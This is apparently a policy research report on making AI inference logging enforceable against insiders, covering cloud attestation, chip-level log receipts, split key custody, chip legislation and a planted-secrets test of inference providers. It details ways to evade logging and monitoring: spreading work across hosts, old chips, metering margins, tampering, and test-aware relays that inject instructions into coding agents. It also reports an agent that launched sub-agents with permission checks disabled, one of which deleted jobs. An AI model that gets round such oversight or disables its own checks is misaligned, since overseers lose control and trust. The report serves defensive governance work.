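A developer could evade the scheme by splitting its work among several hosts, none of which would see the whole, or by moving to a country with laxer rules. Heim and colleagues therefore want hosts to report in a standard way and governments to coordinate. Their proposal also targets customers whose computing jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. A few insiders asking a finished model for advice would need computing that costs a tiny fraction of that.

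### The fate of know-your-customer rules

A know-your-customer rule requires a company to verify who its customers are. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to impose such a rule on American cloud companies for their foreign customers, and to make the companies report foreigners who trained highly capable models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. He left in place a 2021 order about foreign hackers, on which the proposal also rested. Heim and colleagues had wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers who used frontier-scale computing power, which would have included the leading American developers.

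The government has since used export controls to make hosts look more closely at some foreign customers. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on American technology.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by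 the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, and those already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

Data centre operators now have a strong reason to find out who ultimately owns a customer and to add up that customer's chips across sites. A logging rule for hosts would need the same information. But the export rule doesn't cover what the chips are running, and it doesn't apply to American developers' own use. Its threshold of 760 chips would also be far too high to catch insiders, since that many would fill 95 servers of the kind that ran Llama 4 Maverick in Anthropic's tests.

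### A rule for starting a model

A host could enforce logging as follows.

1. The developer publishes a hash of its serving software, the program that passes prompts to the model. Outside auditors confirm that this program logs every prompt before the model receives it.
2. When a rented machine starts, it sends the host a remote attestation. The host connects the machine to the network only if the software matches an audited version.
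3. Every ten minutes, the machine sends the host a log receipt covering all the entries it has made since the last one.
4. If a receipt fails to arrive, the host warns the developer. After a second failure, it disconnects the machine.

The host would have to check only a few signatures and would not read any prompts. A separate organisation should run the log, because a host that kept it could cover for a valuable customer. Someone would also have to check the host. A regulator could rent machines under another name, start unapproved software on them and see whether the host refused to connect them.

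Regular receipts show that a machine is in contact with the log, but the host relies on the audited software to log every prompt. The host can roughly check the log against its own metering by comparing the chip time a developer used with the work recorded. Suppose a developer rents 1,000 servers, or 24,000 server-hours a day, and the host can predict use from the log to within 2%. The developer could then hide 480 server-hours a day, enough to run 20 servers all day without logging. The comparison would expose a large secret service but miss use by a few plotters, so the host would have to attest every machine separately.

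Research machines are the biggest loophole. If the rule covered only the machines that serve customers, the executive could use a research machine instead. Extending the rule to research machines is hard because a developer's engineers change their experimental software many times a day, and auditors can't approve each version in advance. Metering inference doesn't help much, because some training methods also use huge amounts of it as the model attempts tasks. A weaker rule could require an audited program to log who starts each job and which weights it loads, but not the prompts. An investigator would then at least learn that the executive had loaded the unrestricted model, and when.

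The rule would also have to allow for log failures, because disconnecting every machine when one log failed would take down services that hospitals and banks depend on. The host could accept receipts from any two of several independent logs, an arrangement similar to Chrome's, so that machines would stay connected if one log failed.

### Hosts that own part of the developer

The rule works only if the host and the developer are different companies. Google runs its Gemini models in its own data centres, and Meta and xAI also own large ones. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape oversight by calling its computer use internal. That would formally bring these companies under the rule, but the person refusing to start the executive's model would work for the same company as the executive.

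OpenAI and Anthropic have relied mainly on machines rented from companies that also invest in them. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it held roughly 27% of OpenAI, a stake it valued at about $135 billion, and that OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of its cloud services. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024. Court documents reported by *The New York Times* in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic. In November 2025, Microsoft also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Later funding rounds may have changed these percentages.

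On the 2025 figures, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would have cost Microsoft $13.5 billion on paper, besides any lost rent. Google had much less to lose when it threatened to have Chrome reject Symantec's certificates, because Symantec was neither an investment nor a major customer. An investor has reasons to prevent a scandal at a company it partly owns, and may have the influence to insist on logging. But if it discovered a breach, it would probably rather settle the matter privately than switch off the developer's machines.

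A developer that uses several hosts can also avoid a rule that only one of them imposes. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so if only one of them demanded receipts, Anthropic could move its unlogged work to another. Moving a whole service would be slow and expensive, but a few insiders would need only a few servers for unlogged use. The main hosts would therefore have to start demanding receipts together, and even then a developer could buy a small cluster of its own.

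Hosts would find it even harder to refuse governments. Heim and colleagues note that some hosts already store classified government data. A ministry could require unlogged use in its contract, or run the model on its own machines instead.

### Why OpenRouter disconnected three providers

Resellers pass customers' requests on to companies that run the models, and can refuse a company by no longer sending it requests. OpenRouter, one of the largest resellers, handles roughly 25 trillion tokens a day by Miller's count. It removed three providers in November 2026 after an experiment by the security company Dragos. The planted secrets that exposed the breach at Phala were part of that experiment.

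Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that from July to November, Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and working login keys for an empty AWS account. Nobody except Dragos had a reason to use the keys, so any attempt to log in with one showed that someone had read the prompt, and identified which prompt it was.

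Dragos found that attackers had been stealing data from three providers, none of which knew. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and tried some of the keys within hours. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) also reports that some services ignored customers' requests for zero data retention (ZDR).

Some of the leaks happened without a break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that individual sellers on an unnamed marketplace could switch on request logging and keep customers' prompts. One Chinese AI lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. The Chinese developer MiniMax later said that its security monitoring had extracted links from forwarded requests, including some marked ZDR, and automatically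 opened some of them. It said it had since disabled this on the routes it had confirmed.

OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December, but Miller reports that they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. They may not be the same three that Dragos found had been breached. OpenRouter also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, which are providers' access points for particular models. Some belonged to providers that Dragos had flagged, and OpenRouter included others as a precaution. It promised to run similar tests continually and to require validation before restoring an endpoint's status.

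OpenRouter acted on evidence of harm because it had little else to act on. It had treated endpoints as ZDR without independent proof that the providers deleted prompts, so it couldn't tell an honest provider from one that leaked them until somebody used a planted key. Its treatment of the 125 endpoints comes closer to refusing an endpoint for lack of a log receipt, since an endpoint under no particular suspicion could lose its ZDR status until someone validated it. Customers can already tell OpenRouter to use only ZDR endpoints, and OpenRouter could offer a similar setting for endpoints that supply log receipts.

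A reseller could also test whether a provider logs its customers' requests by sending unusual prompts and checking that each one appears in the log. If the provider left out a random fraction *f* of requests, the reseller would detect this with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> after *n* test prompts. If the provider omitted 1% of requests, 300 prompts would give the reseller about a 95% chance of detecting it.

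However, a provider that can recognise the tests can pass them. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes an earlier experiment on 428 services that relay requests to AI models. Seventeen used a planted AWS key, and nine altered the instructions they sent back to a coding agent. One of the nine waited for 50 requests before it began, so a shorter test would have missed it. The tests also would not cover insiders' own use, which doesn't pass through a reseller.

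OpenRouter could also be strict with Phala without losing much business. In the month before the traffic stopped on 11 November, it sent Phala between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day, according to Miller. That was most of Phala's business but no more than 0.3% of OpenRouter's. Cutting off a leading developer would be riskier, because OpenRouter could lose some of its most popular models while the developer could still sell directly to customers.

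## Could AI chips withhold inference until a log returns a receipt?

No AI chip on the market requires a log receipt before it runs a model. The idea is attractive because a developer that owns its data centres has no cloud host that could refuse it. It still needs chips, though, and only a few companies design the best ones. If those chips ran a request only after an independent log had returned a receipt for it, the executive who wants a plan for seizing power could not avoid logging just by ordering engineers to change the company's software.

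### Licences, meters and sealed boxes

Engineers have already designed most of the parts this would need. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence, a small signed file that permits a fixed amount of computing. A meter on the chip counts the work, and at the limit the chip slows down or stops until its operator loads a new licence.

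The chip stores the licence provider's public key in unalterable memory, so it can recognise a forged licence. Each licence works on only one chip, so the operator cannot copy it to others. Each licence also has a serial number, and the chip rejects any licence with a lower number than the last one it used. The meter could count multiplications, energy or data moved to and from memory. James Petrie, who worked out a detailed version in 2024, prefers clock cycles, the chip's internal ticks, because they are easy to count and hard to falsify.

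Chips with simpler locks are already on sale. Intel On Demand makes customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of their processors. Secure Boot, a common feature of personal computers, stops a machine from starting if its firmware (the low-level code that runs the hardware) lacks a valid signature.

To demand a log receipt, a chip would also need something that examines each request. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that could do this, called FlexHEG. It is a tamper-proof enclosure that holds the AI chip, its memory and a smaller computer called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt the data, sign statements about it and block the chip if a rule requires it. Depending on how the device is set up, the chip's owner, a regulator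 or a group of states could have the power to change the rules.

Petrie and colleagues intended their device for treaties under which rival states would check each other's promises about training AI. Their examples include a licence for computations above a certain size, but not a receipt for every prompt. Nobody has built the design below, which combines their device with a transparency log.

### One request, step by step

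Suppose the executive types a prompt on the company's own servers, and the servers contain FlexHEG devices.

1. The guarantee processor intercepts the prompt before it reaches the AI chip, adds a random value so that nobody can uncover the text by guessing, and computes a hash, *p*.
2. It computes a hash of the model's weights, *m*, and reads a signed credential, *u*, that identifies the person asking.
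3. It puts *p*, *m* and *u* into a log entry with a number it has never used before, *r*, then signs the entry and sends it to the log. An auditor of the log can read *m* and *u*, but *p* does not reveal the prompt.
4. The log stores the entry with the time and returns a receipt, which is its signature on the entry's hash, *e* = H(*p*, *m*, *u*, *r*).
5. The guarantee processor checks the signature with the log's public key. Because *r* is new each time, a receipt from an earlier request doesn't fit.
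6. If the receipt is valid, the guarantee processor passes the prompt to the AI chip. Otherwise the chip receives nothing.

The guarantee processor could instead let the chip start at once and hold back the answer until the receipt arrived. The log would issue the receipt while the model ran, so the user would rarely notice a delay. However, a skilled attacker might extract the finished answer from the enclosure without a receipt. Holding back the prompt avoids this, because the chip can't start producing an answer until the receipt arrives.

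Large models run on several chips at once, so the rule must also stop anyone from sending the prompt through a neighbouring chip. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest building the guarantee processor into the network interface controller, the part that connects a chip to the network. The processor would then control the chip's data even if the chip itself could not be trusted.

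### One receipt, a batch or a licence

A log could sign each request separately, as in the steps above, or collect requests for a fraction of a second, hash them into a Merkle tree and sign only the root. Each guarantee processor would then get the signed root and the few hashes that connect its entry to the root. Batching gives the same protection, because every prompt still waits until the log has recorded it.

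A time-limited licence would require fewer checks with the log but provide weaker control. The chip would get a licence from the log to run for, say, an hour, and wouldn't need another until the hour was up. In that time it could run 360 ten-second requests, one after another. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing licences only if auditors have received evidence that the chip's earlier work obeyed the rules. That could expose the executive later, but only after the plan had been produced, and the evidence might not include the request.

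| | How often the log signs | What could still go unlogged | If the log fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Receipt per request** | Once per request | Nothing, if the hardware is sound | Work stops at once |
| **Receipt per batch** | Once per batch | Nothing, if the hardware is sound | Work stops at once |
| **Hourly licence** | Once per chip per hour | Up to an hour's work on each chip | Work stops when licences run out |

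### The price of a receipt

If a provider handled 10,000 requests a second, or 864 million a day, and its log closed a batch every 0.1 second, each batch would hold 1,000 entries. A Merkle tree of that size has ten levels, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024, so each proof would need about ten 32-byte hashes, or 320 bytes. The proofs would total 3.2 megabytes a second, about as much data as one high-quality video stream. The log would sign ten roots a second instead of 10,000 separate receipts.

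Storage is the slower part. A log can sign a receipt while the record is still only in the computer's working memory, but a crash at that moment would erase the record and leave a receipt for something that no longer exists. The August 2026 study *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* measured how much preventing this slows the software on an Apple M4 Pro computer. Without waiting for storage, the software issued 27,193 receipts a second, with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds, and marked each receipt to show that its record might not survive a crash. When it waited for storage to confirm every record, it issued about 242 receipts a second, with a median delay of 16 milliseconds.

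More parallel workers didn't help, because the software wrote the records one at a time to keep their numbering unbroken. The delay rose from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to 32 milliseconds with eight, and most of the increase came from queueing.

At 242 a second, the provider would need 42 such logs to give each request its own crash-proof receipt. Batches of 1,000 remove the problem, because the log has to wait for storage only ten times a second. The study did not time a single write of 1,000 records, which would take longer than a write of one. Building and signing a Merkle tree took 0.12 milliseconds for 100 records and 97 milliseconds for 100,000, so a batch of 1,000 should take about 1 millisecond. Checking a proof and a signature took about 0.03 milliseconds. A guarantee processor would probably be slower than an Apple computer, but even if it were a hundred times slower,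 the check would take only about 3 milliseconds.

An average request would therefore wait 0.05 seconds for its batch to close, about 0.02 seconds for storage and signing, and perhaps 0.05 seconds for the journey to the log and back. That makes 0.12 seconds, or 1.2% of a ten-second answer. An unlucky request that just missed a batch would wait 0.17 seconds. An agent would feel the delay more, because it calls the model over and over. If it made 100 calls of two seconds each, the receipts would add 12 seconds to 200, or 6%. (CORDE's declarations added less than half a percent to its agents' tasks, but CORDE logged only the data that left, not every call to the model.)

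### Arithmetic without names

Making sure the log entry is true would be much harder. The company's software turns each prompt into arrays of numbers for the AI chip to multiply, and usually groups it with other people's prompts to be processed together. Nothing in the numbers shows who is asking or why. The guarantee processor can hash what arrives, but it has to take the requester's identity from the credential, which the executive could have falsified if the company issues it. The software in the August study had the same gap, since it recorded whatever model, user and time the calling program supplied.

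The hash of the weights is more useful. If an auditor keeps a list of a company's released models, an unfamiliar hash in the log shows that somebody used a different model, perhaps the unrestricted copy. But the company's researchers produce new versions all the time, so the log would contain thousands of unfamiliar hashes, nearly all from legitimate work.

The chip would also have to recognise inference. Companies use the same chips to train models, and scientists use them to simulate the weather or protein folding, which involve no prompt. O'Gara and colleagues suggest telling these jobs apart by patterns such as how many chips work together and how steadily. They expect evaders to disguise those patterns with irrelevant calculations or to split the work among data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also think that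 outside measurements such as power use would probably not be enough against a determined government, although inspectors might do better with temporary access to the code.

A stricter rule would require a receipt for every job, not just inference. A plotter then couldn't avoid the log by disguising inference as another kind of job, but could still log it falsely as a weather simulation. To catch this, an auditor would have to notice that the job had loaded a language model.

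Most published proposals for controlling chips are designed to stop the training of dangerous models, so they would not block the executive's request. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how fast data can flow in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. This would stop the group from joining a large training run but still let it answer text prompts efficiently, which is what the executive needs. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, combine licences, limits on computing and chip registries into a "pause button" for training.

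### Chips already sold

Adding a feature to new chips would not change the chips that customers already own. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add FlexHEG hardware to all the leading designs. The older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If the manufacturers started in December 2026, the process would end between mid-2030 and late 2034.

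For inference, even that estimate is optimistic. It counts a chip as obsolete once nobody can develop frontier models with it, but an old chip can still run inference for years after that. Eight Nvidia H100s, a design from 2022, were enough to run Llama 4 Maverick in Anthropic's tests. A plotter could keep a few old servers and avoid the new ones, unless the company's best models had become too demanding for the old hardware.

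Petrie and Aarne describe three quicker routes. A manufacturer could fit the guarantee processor to existing machines by replacing a part such as the network interface controller. The manufacturer could also issue new firmware that makes a chip ask for authorisation from time to time. Or the operator could run checking software on the ordinary processors that manage the AI chips, and use remote attestation to show that the right software was running.

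Each of these is easier to defeat than a purpose-built chip. An added part may be easier to disconnect. Software is easy to replace, so relying on it requires somebody to examine the attestation. Firmware is better protected because Secure Boot rejects unsigned versions, but an attacker with physical access to the machine can disturb the voltage while the chip checks the signature. A chip without protection against this can accept an invalid signature and run the attacker's firmware.

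### When the owner is the attacker

Chip security usually protects a chip's owner from other people. O'Gara and colleagues point out that here the attacker may be the owner, who has the chip in hand and plenty of time. They divide attackers into those who spend little and fear discovery, those who spend heavily but want to stay hidden, and those who spend heavily and don't care about being discovered.

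A seal that shows signs of tampering may deter the first two kinds, as long as somebody inspects it. A company that plans to stay in business would not want an inspector to find broken seals. Defending against the third kind requires an enclosure that responds to tampering. In the FlexHEG design, a break-in erases the device's secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The executive in the example belongs to the second kind until the seizure of power begins, and to the third kind after that.

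Tampering defences would have to be far more reliable for preventing unlogged inference than for the treaties that FlexHEG's designers had in mind, because an attacker may need to break into far fewer chips. Someone who wants to train a frontier model secretly would have to break into thousands of enclosures, and an attack that ruined one chip in five would be expensive and hard to hide. A few people who want to use a model secretly may need to break into only the eight chips of one server.

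Manufacturers would also have to agree to build this mechanism into their chips. As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne think developers could tolerate an increase in hardware costs of 1 to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% if leaders were strongly committed. The chip designer would not always be independent of the developer. Google designs its own AI chips, so for Gemini it would be installing a mechanism meant to restrain itself.

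### When no receipt comes

If the log fails or a network cable breaks, the chip must either keep running without receipts (fail open) or stop (fail closed). Failing open is safer for Chrome, because an attacker would have to keep a browser from updating for ten weeks to switch off its check. If a chip failed open, the executive could get around the check just by unplugging the network cable. A chip that failed closed would stop working whenever the log did, and whoever ran the log could switch off other people's chips.

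If a chip accepted receipts from any two of several logs, as a cloud host could, failing closed would interrupt inference less often. Suppose there are three logs, each out of service 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two logs are down at once is about 3 × 0.001<sup>2</sup>, or three in a million, which comes to about a minute and a half a year. The failures wouldn't be fully independent, because the same software bug or severed cable could affect all three logs.

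For longer failures, the guarantee processor could keep a reserve of requests that it allows without a receipt. It might allow 1,000, number and store their log entries inside the enclosure, and then stop until it had delivered them to a log. A plotter could use up the reserve and destroy the device before it reconnected. An auditor could still see that the chip had stopped reporting and never came back, but the plotter would have the 1,000 answers. The reserve should therefore be small, and machines that nobody relies on in an emergency, such as research servers, don't need one.

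Some government data centres have no connection to outside networks. A chip there could get receipts only from a log in the same building, so the ministry that ran the building would control both the chip and the log.

### Metering as a fallback

If chips can't wait for receipts, they could still count their work and sign the totals. An auditor could then compare the totals with the log, just as a cloud host could compare its own metering with the log. This could come sooner because many modern AI chips already keep such counts, but the counters would need protection from tampering. Scher and Thiergart describe a version for treaties in which a data centre declares what its chips have done, lets inspectors check samples, and shows that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a violation.

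Comparing chip-hours with the log works well against large violations, but it can miss smaller ones. The time an answer takes depends on its length, how many requests the chip handles together and how much earlier work it can reuse, so an auditor can't predict chip-hours exactly from the log. A company with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If the auditor could predict that total only to within 0.5%, the company could use 12,000 chip-hours a day for unlogged work without being detected.

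Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10<sup>25</sup> calculations as a possible first ceiling for a training run. An H100 working at 40% of its top speed would need about 7 million hours to do that many. A company that took 12,000 chip-hours a day would need 19 months to finish the run in secret, and auditors would have plenty of chances to notice. But the executive's group could run eight chips day and night and use 192 chip-hours a day, less than a sixtieth of the margin.

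Separate readings for each chip would help if the group always used the same eight, because the readings would show a lot of work on those chips and no log entries. But the group could spread its prompts over the whole fleet, using about seven seconds per chip per day. No realistic improvement in measurement would detect such small amounts. Metering can rule out a secret training run and limit how far automated plots could grow, but it can't rule out requests for advice.

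### Congress and Nvidia

American legislators are close to requiring a feature in AI chips for the first time, though it is meant to catch smugglers. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

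The draft allows inspections of data centres, statements by companies, or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In the last method, a server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a key that the chip's owner can't read, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds of the challenge being sent comes from no more than about 1,000 kilometres away.

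A chip that can do this has some of what it would need to request a log receipt, including a secret key and regular contact with an outside server. But it keeps working whatever the server replies, and the bill's supporters insist on that. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The fund concludes that the bill forbids such mechanisms, but the quoted words only establish that the bill does not require them. A manufacturer could still add one by choice, though requiring chips to wait for receipts would take a new law.

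Nvidia designs most of these chips. On 30 November, before Congress acted, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must run its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips and can check their location, health and integrity. Nvidia has not said that the software records prompts or withholds computing.

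The announcement is still relevant to logging because it shows that a chipmaker can impose conditions on customers without waiting for a law. An executive of International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the software if that helped its customers get approval to buy chips. Nvidia could make a similar demand about logs, but it would be asking its largest customers, several of which are developing their own chips.

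### Objections from chipmakers and privacy advocates

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could of course do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked for confirmation. Even if Foster's account is right, it concerns a chip that reports its location and is not evidence that manufacturers could easily build one that examines every prompt.

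Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Back doors are a real concern because anyone who wants to stop a chip could target a mechanism built to do so. *Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, makes this argument even against location tracking alone. The argument is stronger for a guarantee processor, which handles all of a chip's data and could leak the prompts it was supposed to hash. Petrie and colleagues want to publish the whole design so that anyone can look for such flaws. But published code can go a long time without a thorough review, as the missed weaknesses at NEAR AI and Venice show.

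Privacy is a separate problem that good engineering would not solve. O'Gara and colleagues warn that regulators with too much knowledge of what chips are doing, and too much power to restrict it, could spy on people or suppress lawful work. Hashing the prompts would hide what people asked, but the log would still show who used which model, and at what second, for every customer of every company that bought the chips. A journalist's source or a government's critic might have good reason to fear that record.

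The guarantee processor could avoid most of this by requiring receipts only for models that the company has not released to the public, or for copies without the usual safeguards, and letting customers' requests through unrecorded. The log would cover a few thousand employees instead of a billion users. The chip can tell the two kinds of model apart by the hash of their weights, and would have to treat any model with an unrecognised hash as internal.

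## Could a developer's own staff be locked out of unlogged use?

A developer could use existing chips to encrypt its weights and give the key only to machines that could show they were running software that logs every prompt. This is difficult because the protection has to work against the people who run the machines, write the software and would normally look after the key.

### How the key reaches the model

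*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, describes most of such a lock. Its design is meant to protect developers' weights and users' data from thieves, cloud hosts and one another. It relies on a key management service, a program that holds encryption keys and follows a written policy on who may use them. With logging added, the design would work as follows.

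1. The developer encrypts the finished weights with a data key. The key service encrypts the data key with a second key, which never leaves the service. The developer then destroys every readable copy of the weights and the data key.
2. A server starts an approved program in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and copies the encrypted weights into it.
3. The TEE sends the key service the encrypted data key and a remote attestation, which contains a hash of the program and a temporary public key.
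4. The key service checks the hardware's signature and looks for the hash on its list of approved programs. If the hash isn't there, the service refuses.
5. Otherwise, the service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and returns it. Only that TEE can read it.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE. For each prompt, it obtains a log receipt before running the model.

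If the executive who wants a plan for seizing power told an engineer to delete the logging step, the altered program would have a different hash, so the key service would not give it the key. The key service checks a server only when the server loads the model, so the approved program must also stop by itself if receipts stop arriving.

This depends on who controls the list of approved programs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit the key service's policy can in effect decrypt the weights. If the service runs in the developer's ordinary cloud account, an administrator could approve a program that keeps no logs with a single edit. Moving the service to a machine the developer owns protects against a dishonest host, but not a dishonest developer. Their safest option puts the key service inside a TEE as well, where nobody can read its keys and its rules are part of the attested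 software.

### Three signatures out of five

Several independent organisations could share control of the list so that the developer can't approve its own programs. The five custodians might be a cloud host and an auditing firm in the United States, a Swiss university, and government AI institutes in Britain and Japan. Each would have its own signing key. The key service would add a program to its list only if at least three custodians had signed the program's hash, and changing the custodians would also require three signatures.

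The developer proposes a new version and publishes the source code. Each custodian builds the program from that code, checks that its hash matches the proposed one, and looks for any way a prompt could reach the model unlogged. The program does little except load weights, log prompts and run the model, so it should need few updates, and one version may work for many models.

Approving a program that skips logging takes three of the five custodians, so a plotter has ten possible trios to corrupt. If the developer held one of the keys, the plotter would need only two of the other four custodians. If the host also held a key and went along because it had invested in the developer, the plotter would need only one of the remaining three. The American government could perhaps order the two American custodians to sign, but it would still need a third signature.

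Any two of the five custodians can be away, but the other three must then all agree. If three are missing or refuse, nobody can approve a new version. Programs already on the list keep running, so customers may notice nothing, but the developer can't repair a security flaw.

The table compares different thresholds, assuming for illustration that each custodian has a 10% chance of giving in to a plotter and a 10% chance of being unavailable on a given day, independently of the others.

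| Signatures needed | Chance that a plotter gets enough | Chance that updates stop on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three signatures would stop updates on about three days a year, and requiring four would stop them on about thirty. The protection also depends heavily on the custodians being independent. Under the three-signature rule, the plotter's chance of getting enough signatures rises from 0.9% to 5.2% if one custodian is certain to cooperate, and to 27% if two are.

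Withdrawing a program's approval should take fewer signatures than granting it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attacks in which someone brings back a retired program with a known flaw and uses it to access the model's weights. If any two custodians could remove a program from the approved list, they could respond quickly to such a flaw, but they could also shut the model down.

### Every readable copy

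The lock does not help if the executive can find an unencrypted copy of the weights elsewhere, and a developer normally has many. The training cluster holds the weights in readable form throughout training. It also saves checkpoints, snapshots from which training can resume after a failure, and one from the last days of training may be almost as capable as the finished model. Researchers make further copies to test the model without safeguards, train it for particular tasks, or study how it works. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to inference and note that an insecure backup could defeat it.

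They suggest two ways to deal with the copies left over from training. The developer can train on well-guarded machines and destroy the readable weights as soon as it has encrypted a copy, or it can train inside a TEE, so that no person ever has a readable copy. Destroying the weights is much easier, but outsiders would have to take the developer's word that no readable copy survived. Only training inside a TEE would give the custodians good evidence of that, and they would also have to know about every training run.

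Researchers would lose a lot if the developer sealed everything. Someone studying how a model represents an idea has to read its internal values as it runs, and an engineer looking for a fault may want a copy of the machine's memory. TEEs are designed to prevent both. Experimental software also changes too often for anyone to approve each version, so the custodians would face the same problem as a cloud host's auditors.

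A research TEE could instead run any program but record everything that leaves it, much as CORDE records an agent's outgoing requests. Limiting the rate at which data leaves would not be enough. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model are about a terabyte, so copying them out would take about 28 hours under a cap of 10 megabytes a second. But a 2,000-word plan for a coup is only about 12 kilobytes and would pass through almost instantly. Recording the output would preserve the plan as evidence, unless the plotter had disguised it as experimental data.

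Developers would also want emergency access, because losing the key service's master key would destroy a model that may have cost billions of dollars. A copy in the chief executive's safe would defeat the purpose. The custodians could hold the backup jointly by a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, in which the key is the starting value of a curve and each custodian receives one point on it. Let the key be 7 and the curve

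*f*(*x*) = 7 + 2*x* + *x*<sup>2</sup>

The five custodians receive *f*(1) to *f*(5), which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three points determine the curve, so the first three custodians can recover the key as 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two points fit curves with many different starting values, and real systems do the arithmetic so that two points reveal nothing. The custodians should combine their points only inside a new TEE, since anyone who saw the recovered key could copy it.

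### What developers' controls cover now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the fullest recent account of a developer's internal controls. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, lists ten controls that protect the weights, including two-person approval for access, limits on outgoing data, a list of permitted programs, and hourly identity checks for staff with special cloud rights. Anthropic withheld caveats about six of the ten. Anthropic also says that the protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, and that no frontier developer yet meets that standard.

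Two-person approval resembles split custody, except that both people work for Anthropic. It should stop a single dishonest engineer, but it would be a much weaker obstacle to an executive who could choose both approvers or give them orders.

Anthropic also has AI models read samples of its staff's AI traffic afterward. The rates in the blog's summary describe the system in roughly the first half of 2026.

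| Internal traffic | Share that the monitors read |
|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | All |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

An executive's request for a plan in an ordinary conversation, without any tools, would fall into the last row. If the monitors read a random 0.02% of such prompts, an executive who sent 100 would have about a 2% chance of having any of them read. The monitors also look for misbehavior by models, not by people. After a filter removes false alarms, staff review about 50 cases a week by hand.

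Two incidents in the report show how AI use can go unlogged without anyone plotting to hide it. In one, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents only because the jobs disappeared. It thinks the deletion was a mistake but can't confirm this, because it has no record of what the agent did.

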